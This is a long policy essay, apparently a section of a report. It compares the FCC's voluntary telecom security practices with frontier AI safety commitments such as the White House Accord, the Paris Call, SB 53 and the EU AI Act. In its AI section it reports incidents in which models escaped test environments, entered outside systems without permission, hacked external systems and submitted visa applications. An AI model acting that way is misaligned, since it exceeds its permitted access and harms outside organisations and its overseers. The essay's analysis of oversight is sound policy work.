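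GAO cannot overturn an FCC order, so its decision did not by itself restore the January ruling. Congress could void the withdrawal through a resolution, and the January ruling would then presumably apply again. But the President would have to sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each house would have to override a veto. Even then, the FCC could decline to enforce a ruling that its majority considers unlawful.

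### The Warner–Cruz bill

On the day of the FCC's vote, Warner, a Democrat, said that voluntary measures alone had not been enough and called for "clear, enforceable expectations". In September 2026 he and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill for more voluntary practices, which Warner called "a good start". His change in position probably reflects what could win Republican support, since Cruz presented the bill as an alternative to "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated".

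The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* would create a working group in the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. Its members would come from seven federal agencies and offices, including the FCC and the National Security Agency, and from large and small carriers, equipment and software suppliers, state and local governments, and universities. The listed categories do not include consumer or privacy groups. A Commerce Department official and a co-chair elected by the industry members would lead the group.

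The group would have to meet within 120 days of the bill becoming law and, as Starks reported, write its practices within 18 months. It would review them every two years and after major incidents. If the bill became law at the start of 2027, the practices would be due in mid-2028, almost four years after the public learned of Salt Typhoon.

Members with suitable clearance could see classified information in closed sessions, which might help them respond to attacks that the government cannot discuss in public. They would have to disclose conflicts of interest publicly and stay out of votes from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". The voting rule may be difficult to apply to a carrier's employee, because almost any security practice affects a carrier's costs.

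The councils have already written several sets of practices for the telecom sector, although a summary of the bill describes a common set as the missing element. Finding out which carriers follow the advice has been harder, so the bill's certification scheme is a more useful addition than another set of practices. A company could ask an independent assessor to certify that it had adopted the practices and was maintaining them. The working group would set the criteria for assessors.

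Certification would be better evidence than a company's description of itself if assessors tested equipment instead of only reading policies. But it would be optional, so a carrier with poor security could choose not to apply. It would have more effect if large customers, such as government agencies, refused to buy from uncertified carriers.

Legal protection could also encourage companies to take part. In November 2026 EPIC warned in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that the bill would limit companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them. Narrow protection for certified companies might be a reasonable trade, since they would have passed an outside test, but broad protection could weaken some of the few existing incentives. In January 2025, for example, Washington State sued T-Mobile under the state's consumer protection law, alleging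 that the company had failed to manage cybersecurity risks adequately. The FCC had cited that lawsuit and state security laws when it described carriers' existing duties.

In the previous Congress, Senator Ron Wyden had drafted a bill with a mandatory alternative, the *Secure American Communications Act*. It would have required the FCC to write cybersecurity rules, and each carrier's chief executive and head of information security to sign a statement that the company complied. The bill would have treated these rules as rules under CALEA, which would have addressed the majority's later objection that the FCC could not enforce the statute without rules.

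Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Warner–Cruz bill on November 18, 2026, at a meeting that Democrats boycotted (Johnson, 2026, *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*). The committee also advanced a Republican nominee to the FCC. Johnson considered the bill's prospects uncertain, even though its sponsors come from both parties. Democrats will take control of the Senate in January 2027. If the bill has not become law before the current Congress ends that month, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

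## Testing the telecom record against theories of self-regulation

The Warner–Cruz bill would let each carrier decide whether an outside assessor checks its security. Since the early 1980s, scholars of regulation have looked for ways to use companies' expertise without giving them that choice. They have also proposed conditions under which self-regulation should work, and the FCC's voluntary system has met few of them.

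### Company rules with state enforcement

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, started from the shortage of government inspectors. A company can often inspect itself more thoroughly. At one drug factory in Australia, the American parent company sent inspectors unannounced twice a year, usually three for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. However, a company that can police itself may not want to. Braithwaite expected voluntary programs to stop many violations that were cheap to stop and to ignore most of the expensive ones.

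Under Braithwaite's alternative, enforced self-regulation, companies would still write the rules:

1. Each company writes rules that suit its own operations.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. Citizens' groups can comment first.
3. The company sets up an independent group to enforce them. The group's director must tell the regulator whenever management overrules the group, and failing to do so is a crime.
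4. Government inspectors check that the group is independent and strict enough.
5. The state can punish the company for breaking its own rules.

The FCC's councils also let the industry write the text, but the other steps are missing.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) added a theory of when to punish. They argued that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and that treating them as criminals makes them resentful. But a company that cares only about profit will take advantage of a regulator that never punishes. They recommended that the regulator start with persuasion, move to tougher measures if the company does not cooperate, and ease off when it does.

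They drew the measures as a pyramid because a regulator should use the mild ones at the bottom most often. In one example, the measures rise from persuasion to a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally loss of the company's license. A similar pyramid for whole industries rises from self-regulation to enforced self-regulation, then to detailed government rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to detailed rules with automatic punishment.

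The middle steps make the threat credible. If a regulator's only power is to take a television station off the air, the station can safely assume that the regulator won't use it for an ordinary offense. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted citizens' groups involved, because a regulator that cooperates with an industry for years may come to serve it. Their evidence for the pyramid was suggestive. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, but it could not show whether these agencies got better results.

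Another approach is to require a plan and leave its content to the company. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish this from rules that specify equipment or procedures and rules that specify results. American meat plants, for example, must identify the points where contamination could occur, set their own limit for each and keep records of their checks. Coglianese and Lazer note that this approach resembles enforced self-regulation. The main difference is that the regulator may not have to approve the plan, as with meat plants, which need no advance approval.

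In theory, requiring companies to write plans should work best when the companies differ greatly and results are hard to measure. Both are true of telecom security, so the FCC had good reason to require plans in its 2025 rule on undersea cables. The case for requiring plans is weaker for reliability, because a regulator can count outages and reward or penalize companies for the results, as Noam proposed in 1991.

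### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without outside inspection or effective penalties. In 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices and assess their own progress each year. When King and Lenox (2000) studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

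King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and nonmembers, adjusting for the danger of each chemical and the size and products of each plant. Members improved no faster than nonmembers between 1990 and 1996. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but this difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies.

The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, so an observer who looked only at members could easily have credited the program. Claims that best practices explain the reliability of American telephone networks have the same weakness. King and Lenox could compare members with nonmembers because they had a membership list and figures for each plant, but outsiders have no comparable data for telephone carriers.

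The study covered only emissions, and members may have reported theirs more carefully than nonmembers did. The program may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. The program later added outside certification, so the findings apply only to the original version. That version still required more of companies than the FCC's councils did, since members had to report their progress to the association.

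American nuclear operators accepted much closer supervision. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

These two cases show that an operator who ignored INPO's findings had something to lose, but two cases are too few to establish that INPO made reactors safer. The model may also be hard to copy in telecom. There are few nuclear operators, and each knows that an accident at a rival's plant could turn the public against its own, whereas an outage at a small carrier does much less damage to Verizon.

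### The FCC's moves on the pyramid

In the table, "up" means that the FCC moved to a measure with more legal force.

| Subject | What the FCC did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Outage reports, 1992–1994 | Made voluntary reports compulsory, although carriers were already filing them | Up |
| Wireless outage reports, 1999–2004 | Required reports after voluntary trials failed | Up |
| Backup power, 2005–2009 | Adopted a rule after Hurricane Katrina, then gave it up | Up, then down |
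| 911 networks, 2010–2013 | Issued two reminders, then required certification after the derecho | Up |
| Internet routing, 2012–2026 | Accepted a pledge and later proposed compulsory plans, but had adopted none | Stayed |
| Confidential security meetings, 2015–2017 | Never adopted the legal protection for them | Stayed |
| Mobile service in disasters, 2016–2022 | Made a voluntary framework binding | Up |
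| Checks on network changes, 2017–2024 | Repeated its advice after further failures | Stayed |
| Signaling security, 2017–2026 | Asked carriers what they had done | Stayed |
| Carriers' cybersecurity, 2025 | Declared a legal duty in January and withdrew it in November | Up, then down |

All four lasting moves from voluntary practices to binding rules concerned outages or emergency service, where failures are easy to see. None of the four security subjects led to a lasting rule, although the FCC has adopted security rules for undersea cables and emergency alerts.

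The 911 certification rule fits the theory best. The FCC tried persuasion first, then moved up one step to a rule that still let carriers propose alternatives. But it rejected routine inspections. Fairfax County and others could comment on the general rule, whereas Braithwaite wanted citizens' groups to comment on each company's own rules.

The disaster framework is also close to enforced self-regulation, because the industry wrote most of the text before the FCC made it binding. But the same text applies to every mobile network, so it lacks what Braithwaite considered a main advantage of enforced self-regulation, rules tailored to each company.

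For most of the other subjects, the FCC had no steps between sending a reminder and beginning a rulemaking. It cannot fine a carrier for ignoring a voluntary practice, because doing so is not an offense. A rulemaking may take years and will bind careful carriers as well as careless ones. The FCC's position is much like that of a regulator whose only sanction against a television station is to close it. If carriers had even a modest duty to answer questions about each practice, the FCC could enforce that duty against a single company.

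Ayres and Braithwaite recommended that regulators escalate against companies that don't cooperate. In signaling security, the FCC instead answered reports of continuing abuse with more questions. It could not escalate because it did not know which companies were failing to cooperate. Since the FCC didn't follow the theory, this case doesn't prove the theory wrong. Afterward, the largest carriers reported progress and nobody could say what the rest had done, which is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite would have predicted.

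The 2025 withdrawal is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the change of administration probably explains it better than any change in the carriers does. Ayres and Braithwaite do allow a regulator to ease its approach when an industry performs well, and the FCC cited carriers' improvements after Salt Typhoon. But their theory assumes a single regulator with a consistent strategy, and the FCC's majority can change after a presidential election.

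### Does the threat of rules produce voluntary work?

The industry has a reason to offer voluntary work instead when a rule is likely. ATIS advertises that its steering committee helps minimize rulemakings and mandates. Nash, who studied environmental codes in several industries, found that trade associations imposed them only where the public and government thought an industry lacked self-control, could not be trusted or was inherently unsafe. That suggests outside pressure helps create such codes, though the example of Responsible Care suggests a code may change little.

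The timing of several telecom programs also supports the claim. The industry was promoting a new outage reporting initiative while the FCC considered requiring reports in 2004. Mobile carriers agreed to their disaster framework after the agency had proposed publishing each company's share of working cell sites. After Salt Typhoon, carriers described their security improvements in October 2025, while the January ruling was still in force. The FCC credited collaboration, but it could not separate the effect of collaboration from that of a legal duty or the shock of the attack.

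There are counterexamples. Large carriers installed signaling filters even though no rule required them to. Networks around the world have published routing records, even though most of them face no threat of FCC action.

The threat of a rule also has to last. Suppose a rule would cost a group of carriers $30 million, and they could prevent it with $10 million of voluntary work. If they see an even chance that the FCC will adopt a rule that survives, doing nothing costs them $15 million on average, so the voluntary work is worthwhile. If an approaching election cuts that chance to one in five, the average cost falls to $6 million and waiting is cheaper. These numbers are invented, but a new FCC majority did abandon its predecessor's plans in both 2017 and 2025.

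Companies threatened with regulation may also choose the work that is easiest to show a regulator. King and Lenox point out that the chemical industry was protecting its reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution. Carriers facing a possible rule similarly need to persuade the FCC that they are acting. A new framework or a list of improvements may be enough if nobody checks how far each company has carried it out.

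### Britain's code of practice

The United Kingdom backs its advice with legal duties. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, in force since October 2022, requires providers to take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce security risks. Regulations add more specific duties, such as changing default passwords and assessing risks in writing at least once a year. A government code of practice lists 258 measures, with deadlines from March 2024 to March 2028.

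The code is not binding, but the regulator, Ofcom, and the courts must take it into account, and a provider that does not follow it may have to explain why. The approach resembles the FCC's 911 certification but applies to a much wider range of security measures. The code covers the 38 providers with annual turnover above £50 million. Smaller companies have legal duties but are not expected to follow the code. Ofcom can demand information, enter premises, impose penalties and order interim steps, according to its *General statement of policy under section 105Y of the Communications Act 2003*.

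Ofcom (2026) reported on the year to September 2025, when it had assessed the first 67 measures. It found better management of old equipment and more mature handling of incidents. It also found these gaps:

| Finding | Seven largest providers | 31 medium-sized providers |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to miss deadlines for controlling who can use their systems | About 50% | 10% |
| May not apply supplier security measures properly when the supplier is another regulated provider | Just under 50% | 10% |
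| Appear to find meaningful security tests before signing a contract uneconomic or impractical | More than 50% | 25% |

Half of the largest group is only three or four companies, but they serve much of the country. Some expected to miss the deadlines because they were installing longer-term systems. Ofcom did not consider any of the gaps serious enough to open an investigation.

These results are mixed but much more informative than anything the FCC published about American carriers after Salt Typhoon. Ofcom reported, for example, that more than half of the 38 providers appeared to have strong multifactor authentication across their critical functions. Most of its information still came from companies' written answers, which they were legally required to provide. It planned to use inspections and targeted tests more, and in May 2026 it proposed more routine formal assessments, according to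 CMS's *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance*.

Ofcom has used several steps of the pyramid. It gave one provider a written warning for poor answers, and it had earlier found that BT broke the new law by preparing inadequately for failures in emergency call handling. It used no enforcement powers under the Act in the year the report covers. It fined Vonage £700,000 and Gigaclear £122,500 under older rules, both over emergency calls.

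In April 2025, Ofcom banned operators from leasing their signaling addresses to other companies, a practice the FCC had only asked American carriers about.

The cost of the British system is unclear. Ofcom reported significant investment and financial difficulties among smaller providers, but gave no total. The effect on security is also uncertain. The UK government's *Ofcom security report for the period October 2024 to October 2025* described the framework as "proving effective". This fairly describes progress on some measures, but does not show that networks suffered fewer intrusions. Providers reported nine cyber incidents, up from eight the year before, and Ofcom was investigating whether such low numbers were accurate. Reports of other failures fell from 1,518 to 616, but much of the drop came from replacing the old telephone network and from changes in how some companies classified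 incidents.

On November 27, 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into Daisy Communications, which trades as O2 Business. Jackson (2026) reports in *Ofcom UK probe O2 Business over missing security compromise assessments* that Daisy could not produce written risk assessments for 2024 and 2025. Ofcom has not concluded that Daisy broke the law, and there is no suggestion that anyone attacked its network. Ofcom noticed the assessments were missing because it had asked for them, and it can fine Daisy if it finds that the company broke the law.

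## Comparing voluntary AI safety commitments

Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, have made voluntary safety promises to governments. These promises raise many of the same questions as the councils' best practices, such as who wrote the text and whether outsiders can tell if a company has followed it. California and the European Union have turned some of the promises into legal duties. The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements, although in 2026 it also restricted particular models.

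### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed the following July. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, report publicly on what the models could and could not do, and protect the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

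The commitments covered fewer models than this list suggests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any at the industry's frontier at the time. A company could keep releasing models that matched its rivals' without triggering the commitments. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

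At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework defining the risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks, which work roughly like this:

1. The company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon.
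2. It sets a threshold for each ability and tests new models against it.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds stronger safeguards before it goes further.

The company chooses the abilities, the thresholds and the tests, and it can revise all of them later.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models reached outside systems during testing.

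The Accord describes four layers of control but originally set no dates for them. In December the companies agreed to the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports these deadlines from a White House statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Layer | What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | December 31, 2026 |
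| | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent auditor or evaluator | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

Most of these steps, such as hiring an auditor by December 31, are easy to check, which is an improvement on much of the councils' advice. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor's value also depends on what the company lets it see and publish, and a company could meet the hiring deadline with a contract that allows little of either. The minimum standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different one.

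Mascellino reported that the signatories will also meet regularly to work out common safety standards and practices. These meetings are the part of the Accord most like the FCC's councils, although the FCC chose the councils' members and gave them their questions.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord does mention that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but this is a weaker threat than the one Tom Wheeler made to carriers in 2014, because Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules.

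### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on November 9, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six governments and ten companies. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which explains the added governments but not why Sakana AI was missing.

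Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions.

Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training. An outsider could test whether a shutdown mechanism exists and works. The promise on outside evaluation is much looser. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that thinks its existing arrangements are sufficient has apparently promised nothing new.

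Another passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. That could be demanding where such standards exist but adds little elsewhere. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company one point for each indicator its documents showed it met.

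The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), and Apple did worst, meeting four (13 percent). Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. The lower figure is almost certainly right. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the other two that scored above zero did worse, so they must have met one each. The total is therefore eight points out of 48, or 17 percent.

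These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many got full marks because they made no models that produced either. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 percent.

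The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' abilities, for example, but doing so also helps sell the models. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September 2023. The earlier group had a little more time to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues suspected that its business practices fit the commitments better. The studies of chemical plants dealt with this problem by comparing members with nonmembers over time, but nobody has published a similar test of the AI commitments.

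Even with these limits, the public learned more about 16 AI companies from one university study than about carriers from the councils' surveys, which did not name companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the study's six highest scores. The large carriers that shared outage information with one another were likewise the most likely to answer the council's questionnaire in 1995.

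### Evidence from 2026

The evidence since then is less systematic. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its framework the unilateral commitments to stop training or deploying a model if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. The company argued that stopping alone could leave less careful developers setting the pace. In November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision as a reason for calling Anthropic unsafe.

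Anthropic's argument resembles the waiting problem in internet routing, where each network had less reason to act until others did. Anthropic may well be right about its rivals. But the promise to pause was valuable because it would apply when stopping was expensive, and the company withdrew it before it was tested. Because Anthropic did so openly, it's better to say the company changed its promise than broke it.

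The incidents of 2026 are harder to interpret. Mascellino reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. The companies' controls failed, but that does not necessarily mean the companies broke a commitment. They had promised to test for dangerous abilities and report on them, and disclosing the failures is consistent with that promise.

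Basu describes a more damaging New York Times report, which said OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Empowering trust and safety teams was one of the 2023 commitments and one of the five indicators OpenAI had failed in the 2025 study. A scorer working only from company documents could not have found such warnings.

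Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, concluded after the containment failures that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, backed by the power to investigate. The FCC began with mandatory reporting in 1992 and later extended it to wireless carriers because their voluntary reports were so patchy.

### Promises that became law

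California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

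SB 53's approach is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, although no regulator has to approve a company's framework first. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, but it would penalize a company that kept such a commitment on its website and ignored it.

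SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but not to hire any, while the Accord calls for an outside auditor. Voluntary arrangements in telecom were also sometimes more demanding than the law, as with Verizon's backup power.

Wang and colleagues call the European Union's AI Act the clear exception to the voluntary approach that several other jurisdictions took. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

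Independent experts, with advice from companies and others, drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way. Britain's telecom security code works similarly.

### Access before release in the United States

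The federal government took a less formal route. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order on June 2 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

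Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). They returned on July 1. In the meantime OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited, government-vetted group. The company said it did not think this should become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

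Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, and Lee (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The description is fair in one important respect, because a company that has seen the government pull a rival's product from the market will not regard a request for access as optional.

An ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but did not release it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In September, a coalition of advocates asked the President to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered, so outsiders could not tell whether a developer had met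 its terms.

AI developers faced consequences under terms the public could not read, which is nearly the reverse of the FCC's approach. Anyone can read the councils' practices, and a carrier can ignore them without penalty.

### Five points of comparison

No published study seems to have compared AI commitments with the FCC's councils directly. Wang and colleagues liken their method to an index that has graded technology and telecom companies since 2015, but that index covers users' rights, not reliability. The parallels here are therefore inferences from the two records.

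| Question | US telecom | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the practices? | Mostly industry experts, on councils the FCC appoints | Each company for its own framework; governments and companies for joint declarations; independent experts for the EU code |
| Is the wording checkable? | Sometimes; many practices only ask companies to "consider" a step | Sometimes; the Accord's dates are clear, but many other promises are vague |
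| Who verifies? | Usually the company; the FCC after some major failures | Usually the company; researchers using public documents; some government and outside testing |
| What triggers a rule? | Usually a disaster, for rules on equipment or conduct | Expected risks in California and the EU; security fears and incidents in Washington |
| Does a regulator have authority? | Yes for telephone and mobile service; little for home broadband | Yes in the EU and, more narrowly, California; no general federal regulator |

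A council practice has to satisfy engineers from rival companies, whereas a developer can write its own safety framework alone. That lets the developer fit the framework to its own models, but also choose thresholds it expects to meet. The Accord's regular meetings could add some of the mutual criticism found in the councils, but could also lead to the same mild wording if every company has to agree.

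The 2025 study provides a rough measure of how vague the promises were, which the telecom record lacks. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent. Two coin tosses would match about half the time, so the researchers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. This was partly because the commitments were ambiguous. The researchers had to decide, for instance, what counts as "advancing privacy". That promise is vague in the same way as a practice on cooperating over zoning, while the Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor is specific, more like the practice on testing generators.

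**Verification.** Neither AI nor US telecom has had an inspector who routinely checks every major company against a common standard. The Accord could bring AI closer to that than telecom has come, because its auditors would assess whether a company's controls work. FCC certification of 911 networks relies on a company officer's signature, but FCC staff can order repairs. An auditor under the Accord who found a serious fault would report it to a committee of the company's own board.

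**Triggers.** The FCC tended to regulate equipment or conduct only after a disaster. By contrast, the EU and California acted on AI mainly because of risks they expected, and the administration restricted Anthropic's models over security fears. Smaller incidents have also mattered. The first action of the White House's AI task force followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

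**Authority.** *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead that task force. Neither heads an agency with powers over AI developers like the FCC's over telephone companies. An analysis in Just Security argued that the June order could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorized it. Export controls gave the administration a way to stop particular models, but they are a poor basis for requiring developers to test every model or hire an auditor. They resemble the extreme sanction in Ayres and Braithwaite's television station example, which is powerful but hard to use for an ordinary lapse.

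### Where the comparison breaks down

Telephone outages are frequent and usually obvious, and just two years of them gave GAO enough cases to compare their causes. Severe AI failures may be so rare that a clean record is little evidence that safeguards work. If the chance of one were 5 percent a year, ten years would pass without a failure about 60 percent of the time, even if no company improved its safeguards. The FCC could often wait for a pattern of outages before acting, but an AI regulator that did the same might see nothing until the first catastrophe.

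Some AI failures may also stay hidden, as the Salt Typhoon intrusions did. A chatbot that is available every day and rarely gives a harmful answer may still have dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for, just as a reliable network can have intruders in it. For these failures, telecom security is a closer comparison than telecom reliability. It is also a less encouraging one, because the duty that the FCC declared in January 2025 was no longer in force by the end of that year.

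Remedies are better understood in telecom than in AI. Engineers know that a second cable route or a working generator prevents certain outages, so the main question is whether a carrier has installed it. In AI, an auditor can confirm that a company ran its safety tests without knowing whether they would have revealed a danger. Full adoption of today's best practices would therefore be much better evidence of safety in telecom than in AI.

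This strengthens the industry's usual argument against detailed mandates. A law that required a particular test could keep companies running it long after researchers had found it useless. The argument is much weaker against duties to report incidents, keep records and admit outside evaluators, because a regulator can impose those without knowing the right remedy and would use them to learn which remedies work.

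Mistakes may be harder to reverse in AI than in telecom. During its 1990 outage, AT&T could restart its switches, and service returned the same night. A developer that publishes a model's weights, or loses them to a thief, can't recall every copy. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have also left the federal government little room to regulate models whose weights are public. The FCC's usual response, issuing advice after a failure, would come too late for such a model.

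In other ways AI should be easier to supervise than telecom. Meeting every carrier once would have taken FCC staff years, but at two meetings a week officials could meet all six of the Accord's signatories in three weeks. Thorough inspection is practical when there are few developers, as it was with nuclear operators. The Accord does not cover companies that never signed, including foreign developers.

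The lack of an FCC for AI matters, but having a regulator does not guarantee prompt binding rules. The FCC waited at least six years to use its power to make wireless carriers share their networks in a disaster. A new AI regulator with similar powers could also spend years issuing reminders. Congress could grant the powers and also require the regulator to use some of them by a fixed date, such as a deadline for rules on incident reports.
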